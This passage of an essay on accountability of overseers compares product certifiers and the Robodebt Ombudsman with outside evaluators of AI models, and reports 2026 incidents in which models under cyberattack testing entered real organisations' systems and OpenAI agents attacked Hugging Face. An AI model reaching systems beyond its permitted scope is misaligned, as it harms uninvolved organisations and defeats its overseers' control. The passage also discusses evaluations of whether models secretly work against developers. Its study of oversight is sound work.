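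National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned their decision in 2018. The Paris appeal court then found TÜV negligent in 2021. Lawyers for the women had pointed out that PIP bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

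TÜV has always said, correctly, that PIP deceived it too. Whether this excuses TÜV depends on what a careful certifier would have noticed. PIP's staff could hide drums of silicone for a day, but a shortage of approved silicone in several years' purchasing records was harder to hide. Women and surgeons had no access to those records, so they had to trust someone who did.

### The Ombudsman and Robodebt

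Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. From 2015 the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months while she had no income. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, so it would look as if she had hidden income while claiming benefits. The government then demanded money that people often didn't owe.

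The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, began to examine the scheme in early 2017. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this wasn't consistent with the law. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports that a royal commission, a public inquiry, heard evidence that the department running the scheme had kept documents about the scheme's possible illegality from the Ombudsman's office.

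The Ombudsman's office did see newer legal advice, which officials used to persuade the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. According to Lawyers Weekly, this advice allowed averaging as a "last resort", cited no statute or case, and was obviously inconsistent with the 2014 advice. The office therefore knew that the legality of averaging was in question and that the government's written answer was poorly supported, but it did not know that the government's own lawyers had earlier advised against averaging.

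The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised several features of the scheme but did not address whether it was lawful. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission found that doubts about legality should have been obvious to Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman who led the investigation. It also found that he had failed to confront a fundamental issue by not seeking or recommending outside legal advice. In the commissioner's words, the report "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy". Ministers and officials cited the report to defend the scheme, and averaging continued until November 2019.

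Glenn has a partial excuse, because officials misled his office about a document that would probably have changed its view. But that doesn't excuse how he handled the advice he did have. A careful investigator who asks whether a scheme is lawful, and gets a reply that cites no law, should ask again or ask someone else. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the commission's finding that the scheme's "probable illegality" became apparent at the beginning of 2017, when he was investigating.

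The Ombudsman's report can be called a case of wrongful approval even though he never approved averaging, because people expect an ombudsman who thinks a scheme may be illegal to say so. When he published a detailed list of faults that left out possible illegality, readers could reasonably conclude that he had looked into it and found nothing seriously wrong. An overseer who leaves an issue open needs to say so in writing, and has a reason to object publicly if ministers treat the report as an endorsement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed the Ombudsman, along with government lawyers, a tribunal and the information commissioner, among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

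### What AI companies have to have audited

For chatbots, American law has nothing like the EU's notified bodies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would in its early form have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it over personal injury or property damage. The developer would then have been the main party entitled to rely on the certificate, and could have used it against the people it was meant to protect. If the certifier had made a mistake, an injured user might have lost her claim against the developer and had no claim against the certifier either. Such a defence is fair only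 if victims can claim against a careless certifier, or if the developer loses the defence when it withholds evidence.

AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register can expose an auditor who passes everyone, but it does little about the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

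NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but a user harmed by a model couldn't enforce that pledge in court. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

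### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to embed outside evaluators in his company and give them the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were under pressure because their models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already had a joint business group. It also describes an open letter in which evaluators opposed embedding anyone who does other major business with the company under assessment. The evaluators were right to worry, since Accenture could lose consulting work as well as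 an evaluation fee if it annoyed Anthropic, and Andersen was in a similar position at Enron.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is more independent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR can question these redactions in public. Other evaluators start with more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

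On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

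Apollo's task is to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms of this work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

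Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

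The rule on employees is the most worrying part. An evaluator learns where to look largely by talking to people who already suspect something. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

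Zvi approves of the four choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to make them. That is a fair reason to give the company credit for the access it has granted, but it doesn't justify accepting a conclusion that would have required more access.

### Does it suffice to state the limits?

Evaluators of AI almost always work with too little time or access, so they need to know what they are responsible for when they miss something. In September 2026, for example, METR tested a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, for ten business days. METR (2026) discloses at the start of its summary that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. It also states that it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

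If Opus 5.5 turned out to have crossed a threshold in that policy, METR wouldn't be responsible for missing it, since it never claimed to have checked. METR would be responsible, however, if it had misjudged the results of the tests it did run.

An evaluator is therefore responsible for its claims and for whether its evidence supports them, while the developer is responsible for what it didn't let the evaluator see. In Okafor's case, the bank likewise remained responsible for the reviews it had made impossible.

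Stating the limits isn't always enough, however. Suppose Ito has two days to test whether a model can help someone attack a water plant, and she knows a proper test takes two weeks. She writes that she found no dangerous capability and mentions the two-day limit in an appendix. The developer announces that an independent expert has found the model safe. Every sentence Ito wrote is true, but she could have predicted the announcement. She should have stated the time limit next to her conclusion, or refused to draw one, and she should object to the announcement now.

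Under auditing rules, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about one important part of the accounts gives a qualified opinion that names the gap. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, she must disclaim an opinion, so investors know that nobody has vouched for the accounts. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules that everyone recognises, so a company can describe almost any contact with them as independent testing.

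Stating the limits of a check also differs from refusing responsibility for it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a favourable reference for a customer "without responsibility", and an advertising agency that relied on it lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that people who give careless advice can be liable for financial loss, but that the bank's disclaimer protected it. British legislation has since barred businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. This seems morally right, because "I accept no responsibility for this certificate" helps only Marsh, while "I tested the cable only above the third floor" helps the owner decide what to do next.

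METR's November reports are a harder case because Anthropic controlled some of the evidence that readers could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports their estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the company had already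 crossed its own early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the evidence is commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, though commercial sensitivity would justify withholding almost any evidence.

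METR seems to have done enough. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it reached conclusions that were uncomfortable for the company that had given it access. Readers must still trust METR's account of the hidden evidence, so they have to ask how free it is to criticise. METR accepts donations but not fees, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, so METR is clearly willing to refuse its approval.

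A company that can end an evaluator's access has some of the influence that a paying client has. In its process notes for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that it depends on good relations with companies and that this affected its judgment. It offered companies a "silent exit option", resisted only some redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. METR may have had good reasons each time, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. But a more specific disclosure would have helped readers more, because they can't tell from a general one which claims are missing.

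A lack of time can be just as serious. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they disclosed have much worse judgment than human researchers. Readers therefore know to treat the findings as provisional, which was probably the best result available. Even with the same disclosure, the researchers would not have been justified in certifying that OpenAI's agents were now safe.

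### Would liability drive evaluators away?

Heavy liability could leave nobody willing to evaluate AI. Suppose a non-profit with a budget of $10 million evaluates 20 models a year, and each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carelessly missing a fault that causes $2 billion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, its expected bill would be $40 million a year (20 × 0.001 × $2 billion), or four times its budget. It would stop evaluating models, or approve only models that hardly anyone worried about.

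The simplest response is to cap liability. Germany, for example, limits what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary carelessness to €16 million, but the limit doesn't apply if they acted deliberately. A cap of $5 million per case would cut the non-profit's expected bill to $100,000 a year, but it would also weaken its incentive to be careful. If extra testing would halve the risk but cost $500,000 a year, it would save only $50,000 a year in liability. Unlimited liability wouldn't fully restore the incentive, because an organisation with $10 million can't pay $2 billion, and threatening it with more than it owns adds little.

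Insurance could spread the cost, and charging careless evaluators more would give them a reason to improve. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and AI evaluation has hardly any such records. Early premiums would be partly guesswork, and an evaluator that relies on donations might be unable to pay them.

A safe harbour protects an evaluator who follows an agreed procedure, for example by using a published test method, disclosing who paid and reporting every limit on access. This would suit METR or Apollo better than a cap, because it rewards the conduct that readers need. A safe harbour could also turn evaluation into box-ticking, and TÜV's visits to PIP show how little an inspector can learn by following a correct procedure and looking no further. The EU court's condition would help, so an evaluator should lose the protection if it had evidence that something was wrong and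 signed anyway.

None of these protections should reduce what the developer owes. The developer built the model, profits from it and usually decides how much an evaluator may see, so it is better placed than a small non-profit to pay for a disaster. If a certificate let a company escape liability, the company would have a strong incentive to look for the evaluator least likely to refuse one.

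## Shared responsibility: dividing it among many overseers

An AI model may be overseen by a company reviewer, an outside evaluator, a board and a regulator. If all of them miss the same fault, each can blame the others. Organisations add overseers so that somebody will act, and it would defeat that purpose if each addition gave the others a better excuse for failing to act.

### The problem of many hands

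Suppose a ski resort has three safety officers, Keller, Moreau and Rossi, who all get an alert when the wind is too strong for the cable car. Any one of them can stop the car. One afternoon the alert arrives, each officer assumes a colleague will deal with it, and the car keeps running. A gust throws a cabin against a pylon and injures a skier.

Thompson, who has written about the problem of many hands since 1980, considers two ways of dealing with such cases. One is to hold only the organisation responsible. The resort can pay compensation and change its rules without anyone having to work out what each officer was thinking. But this treats everyone who works there alike, so Rossi, who read the alert and put his phone away, is blamed no more than a cook in the resort's restaurant.

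The other way is to look for individuals whose acts or omissions were among the causes, and who can't plead ignorance or compulsion. Thompson thinks this works far more often than people assume, but has limits. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, investigators may identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the mistakes seem tiny compared with the damage.

Thompson treats this gap as a reason to pay more attention to how organisations are designed. The gap may also be less puzzling than it seems. Blame depends on how badly people behaved, and twenty minor lapses can combine to crash an aeroplane while each remains minor. If the faults seem too small for the disaster, that doesn't prove that someone seriously at fault has escaped blame.

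### The excuse from alternative cause

Rossi might say that anyone else in his job would have ignored the alert too. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause, and rejects it because everyone could use it equally well, which would leave nobody responsible.

That result is unwelcome, but it doesn't quite refute the excuse, because there may be disasters for which nobody is responsible. A better reason to reject it concerns causation. Suppose the resort's system would have stopped the car only if two of the three officers had pressed their buttons, and all three ignored the alert. Keller can truthfully say that pressing hers would have changed nothing. Thompson would still count her omission as a cause, because it would have been necessary for the car to keep running if Moreau had pressed his button. Porter and colleagues would agree, because Keller's and Moreau's failures to press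 were together enough to keep the car running, and neither was enough alone.

The excuse can also be confused with a much better one, that even a careful overseer would have missed the problem. Marsh, the lift inspector who stayed at home, might say that any other inspector in his firm would have done the same, but this shows only that the firm employs lazy inspectors. If he had gone to work and missed a crack that any careful inspector would have missed, he could fairly say so, because that is evidence that he did his job properly.

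Thompson finds the poor version in public discussion of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Many people believe that the attacks would have happened whatever any one official had done. Even if that is true, senior FBI officials can be responsible for ignoring repeated warnings from their own field officers without being responsible for the whole disaster.

### Dividing responsibility or sharing it in full

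People often talk as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility for any harm. On this view, the more responsibility Keller has for the skier's injury, the less is left for Moreau and Rossi. If the resort had employed a fourth officer who also ignored the alert, each of the first three would have been a little less responsible, even though they would have behaved exactly the same.

The alternative is that several people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defended this view in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). A person who does wrong with five accomplices needn't be less to blame than one who acts alone. Baum and colleagues take the same view of the deployer and provider of an AI agent. This view fits the cable car case better, because each officer had the duty, got the alert and could have stopped the car.

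Compensation is different, because a victim should receive it only once for the same injury. Suppose the skier's injuries cost her £1 million, and a court finds that the resort, an inspection firm and an equipment certifier all negligently contributed, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the full £1 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If the resort is bankrupt, the other two must cover its half. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share, so the resort's bankruptcy would leave her £500,000 short.

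English law generally applies joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause a single injury that can't be divided among them. Many American states have restricted it, partly because a defendant with a small share of the responsibility can end up paying almost all the damages. But if the resort can't pay, it seems fairer for the loss to fall on the negligent certifier than on the skier.

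Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole sum, but the wrongdoers divide the bill among themselves. A wrongdoer's share of the bill doesn't measure its blame. A certifier that pays 20 per cent may have behaved disgracefully, and its conduct isn't excused because others pay the remaining 80 per cent.

### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a way of measuring how responsible someone is for an outcome in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An agent's degree of responsibility is

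1/(k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0.

When any one officer can stop the cable car, the accident depends on each of them. Keller could have prevented it by pressing her button, even if nothing else had changed, so *k* = 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. The same is true of Moreau and Rossi. If it takes two officers to stop the car, one colleague has to change his behaviour before Keller can make a difference by pressing her button, so *k* = 1 and each officer's degree is 1/2.

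| Officers needed to stop the car | k | Degree for each officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The totals show that the measure doesn't divide a fixed sum. It also gives a sensible result when one officer acts. Suppose two officers must press their buttons and only Moreau does. His degree is 0, and Keller's and Rossi's both rise from 1/2 to 1, because a press by either of them would now have been enough.

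Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each of her voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result. If she wins by 6 to 5, each of her voters has a degree of 1.

They treat knowledge separately, through a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what he believed beforehand. If Rossi thought there was a 50% chance that one button was enough and a 50% chance that two were needed, his degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

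Despite the name, this isn't a full account of blame. The calculation would give the same score to a tourist who happened to be standing beside an emergency stop button, though she had no duty to watch the wind, and to an officer who had fainted. It also leaves out influence. If Rossi had told the others to ignore the alert because stopping the car annoyed customers, he would be more to blame than they are, even though all three would have the same degree.

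The number of changes also does not measure how likely they were. Keller's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether Moreau was reaching for his button or had taken a bribe not to press it.

The measure is most useful for showing how an organisation changes its members' responsibility when it changes its voting rules. If the resort required three officers to agree to stop the car, it would cut each officer's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/3 without making anyone more careful. It would also make the car harder to stop. The manager who wrote the rule should have to explain it, even if it gives the officers a better excuse.

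### Diffusion of responsibility

The arguments so far concern how responsible people are, but how responsible they feel affects whether they act. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead.

In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané published the best-known experiment on shared responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Then one of the other speakers, whose voice was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Many who didn't go for help were trembling and upset, so they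 don't seem to have been indifferent.

On these figures, the victim would have had almost the same chance of help from one, two or five listeners, even though each listener was less likely to help in a larger group. If five people each have an independent 31 per cent chance of helping in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. For two people with a 62 per cent chance each, it is about 86 per cent.

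Findings from real emergencies can be more hopeful. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten cases, and this was more likely when more people were present. The study measured whether *anyone* helped, so it doesn't contradict Darley and Latané's finding that each person becomes less likely to help as the number of bystanders grows. People on a street can also see the fight and whether anyone else has stepped in.

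Overseers' situation is usually closer to that of the students on the intercom. Keller couldn't see whether Moreau had picked up his phone. A board member may not know what the outside evaluator tested, and a quiet software fault gives overseers much less reason to act than a man shouting for help. But overseers have a job to do and may have training, which the students didn't, so the 1968 percentages may not apply to them.

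### How a second checker can add very little

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient gets it. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always followed the rule, but the second nurse rarely checked independently, because she usually already knew what the first had concluded. Where the rule required two nurses, the researchers found no clear reduction in errors compared with a check by one nurse. This was an observational study at one hospital, so it can't show that double-checking never works.

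People may also relax when the first checker is a machine. In an experiment by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues (2023), 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half inspected boards that a robot had apparently checked first. Late in the task, those working alone found an average of 4.2 of five defects, while those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking at the boards, which suggests that an overseer can look for just as long and still pay less attention.

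A second checker can be much less useful if she trusts the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's software has 100 faults and a careful checker catches 80 per cent of the faults that reach her, so she misses 20. A second checker who is just as careful, and whose chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on what the first one missed, would catch 16 of those 20. If she instead trusts the first checker, skims the work and catches only 20 per cent of what is left, she would catch 4.

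| Arrangement | First catches | Second catches | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 80 | – | 20 |
| Two careful, independent checkers | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Second checker trusts the first | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Both rely on each other | 70 | 6 | 24 |

The company expected the second checker to prevent 16 more faults, but he prevents only four, a quarter of the expected gain. In the last row, the first checker is also less careful because she knows someone will check after her. Together they miss more faults than one careful checker would alone.

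If a company hires a second checker because the first will miss some faults, he can't defend himself by saying that the first should have found them. His manager is also answerable if she told customers that two people check everything but never found out whether the second caught faults the first had missed. She could find out by hiding the first checker's conclusions from him, or by planting known faults in the work and counting how many he catches.

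Even two diligent checkers may miss the same things if they use the same method or rely on the same information. In 2026, four AI companies had trouble with tests run by the same contractor.

### The 2026 test incidents

Irregular, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated networks for them to attack, and its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the spring of 2026, models from all four companies entered the systems of real organisations during its tests. (OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a separate incident in July.)

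Irregular and its clients were both overseeing the models during the tests. Irregular designed the test environments and had to keep the tests inside them. Anthropic, one of the clients, told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular could review records of what the models did. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests and no reason to watch for them.

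Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a "misunderstanding" between the company and Irregular that left the test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed until July. Anthropic says that testing the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards could have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read more of the records.

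Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. That speed suggests someone could have found them earlier, though by then Anthropic knew what to look for. The incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also reports that such incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, and that the logs of a simulated attack are full of suspicious activity anyway. This is a fair explanation of why reading logs might fail, but it doesn't explain well why nobody tested the connection before the first run, since that check doesn't require finding one bad run among thousands.

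The companies described the fault differently. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI referred to "a testing-environment misconfiguration" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular blamed "human oversight", meaning a mistake, for giving an imaginary company the name of a real website, and promised to agree each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

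Anthropic's approach is sensible for prevention, because a company that treats the whole problem as its own doesn't wait for its contractor to act first. But it doesn't settle who was to blame, and because Anthropic said "as if", it could still say later that Irregular was at fault. Meta attributes the error to Irregular, which may be accurate, but Meta should still explain how it supervised a contractor that was testing a powerful model on its behalf.

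AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports that an American publication, Effort, said Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility" for the incidents they caused. If a simple check by either company would have revealed the open connection in time, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1, which is consistent with both being fully responsible. Whether both were equally to blame depends on what each had agreed to check and what it had reason to believe about the other. A contractor that had promised a sealed environment would be more to blame than one that had told its client the connection was open.

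In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then described all four labs' cases as the same issue. She argues that the cases therefore look more like poor supervision of one supplier than four labs losing control of four models. She is largely right about the cause, but the shared cause also means that the labs weren't independent safeguards. If any of them had discovered the open connection in April and told Irregular, that might have prevented the incidents in May.

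Responsibility for disclosing the incidents was just as scattered. Irregular said it had informed the relevant developers in late July, but the public learned of the cases one company at a time over about seven weeks. In August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether any other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had waited for its customers to make their statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the account still didn't give the total number of incidents.

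Irregular says it made sure the affected organisations were notified, and those warnings were more urgent than a public statement. A contractor may also owe its clients confidentiality. But if every client can decide when to speak and the contractor waits for all of them, nobody is responsible for telling other AI companies promptly that the same kind of test may be unsafe. The companies could have agreed in advance that Irregular would publish a short notice without naming any client.

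### Naming overseers in advance

Words like "misconfiguration" and "misunderstanding" leave out who should have done what. Thompson makes this complaint about the official commission on the 2001 attacks, which decided not to assign individual blame. The commission reported that "information was not shared", but preventing another such failure requires knowing who had the information and who should have passed it on.

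Anthropic says its investigation follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which engineers use so that colleagues will describe their mistakes honestly without fearing punishment. This needn't conflict with Thompson's view that investigators must find out who made which decisions, so that they can separate personal errors from defects in the organisation. He doesn't think they necessarily have to publish the names. Anthropic lists useful checks in its report but doesn't say which job, at which company, should have included them.

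Thompson's remedy is "design responsibility". He would appoint particular people to watch an organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes, rather than only looking back for the people who designed a defective one, many of whom may have left. If the appointed people neglect this job and disaster follows, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more, but the people he would add have a precisely defined task.

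For Irregular's tests, this might mean that one named engineer at Irregular confirms that the environment is sealed, and one named engineer at the client tests it without relying on the first engineer's answer. A third person would have the job of checking, say every three months, that this arrangement still works and that both engineers have time for it. This person is closest to what Thompson means by an overseer, because she watches the design of the process instead of repeating the test.

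If every overseer needs another above her, the chain never ends. Thompson thinks organisations can often avoid this by setting up oversight bodies side by side, with different perspectives and clear rules about which takes priority. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, for example, he favoured a citizens' council that would advise alongside the government's experts, who tend to come from the same circles as the industry.

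If a higher body is needed, he would give it a different job from the one below. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were, and agencies that gave poor ratings could lose the banks' business. In 2010 the US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to assign an agency to each new such security, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The board would have stopped banks from shopping for a favourable rating without repeating the agencies' work, much as the researchers in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their pollution auditors. Something similar would be useful for AI, since Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

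### Independence and inside knowledge

Thompson wants overseers to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead ignorance. These aims can conflict, as they did when the FAA relied on Boeing's own engineers.

METR's work with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can also start with too little evidence and too little freedom to publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

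Under Anthropic's newer three-tier system, evaluators with more access also have more freedom to publish. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish on terms similar to those of METR, which is in the highest tier. So a company can let an evaluator learn more without weakening its contractual right to publish.

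The informal part of Thompson's tension remains. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluators who work in its offices, on its computers, depend on it operationally to some extent, and they will probably come to like some of the people whose work they judge. METR could reduce this risk by rotating the staff it sends and having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review their drafts, but it can't eliminate the risk without giving up some of what makes the access valuable.

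### Does naming an overseer create a scapegoat?

Critics can object that Thompson's remedy makes it too easy to find someone to blame. Once a company has named a person, everyone else may relax, as the students did when they thought others were listening. After an accident, the company can dismiss that person and change nothing else, which makes them another moral crumple zone if they had little control over the system.

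Since 2016 British banks have had to give named senior managers responsibility for particular areas. In April 2018 TSB relied on a supplier from its parent company's group to move its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised that supplier properly. He hadn't done enough to establish that the supplier was ready.

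Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined over the failure, which gives the objection some support. But supervising the supplier was part of his job, and he had the power to ask harder questions than he did. The bank was also fined, and paid almost 600 times as much. Other executives may have deserved fines too, but that wouldn't make his own failure less serious.

The objection is stronger when the named overseer gets responsibility without power. After 2001 the United States created a National Intelligence Director to coordinate its intelligence agencies, but Thompson notes that the director never received enough authority over their budgets and staff to do the job. Assigning a task to someone who can't carry it out is worse than assigning it to nobody, because other people will think the problem has been solved.

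Naming an overseer can also protect her. If nobody has defined Rossi's job, his managers can claim afterwards that he should have done almost anything. A written statement of what he must watch and what he may stop lets him show that he did his part, or that he asked for help and they refused. Thompson's remedy therefore needs a record of who gave the overseer her powers, what she said she needed and what she was denied. Any investigation that blames her should have to examine that record. She has good reason to turn the job down if the organisation won't agree to this before she starts.
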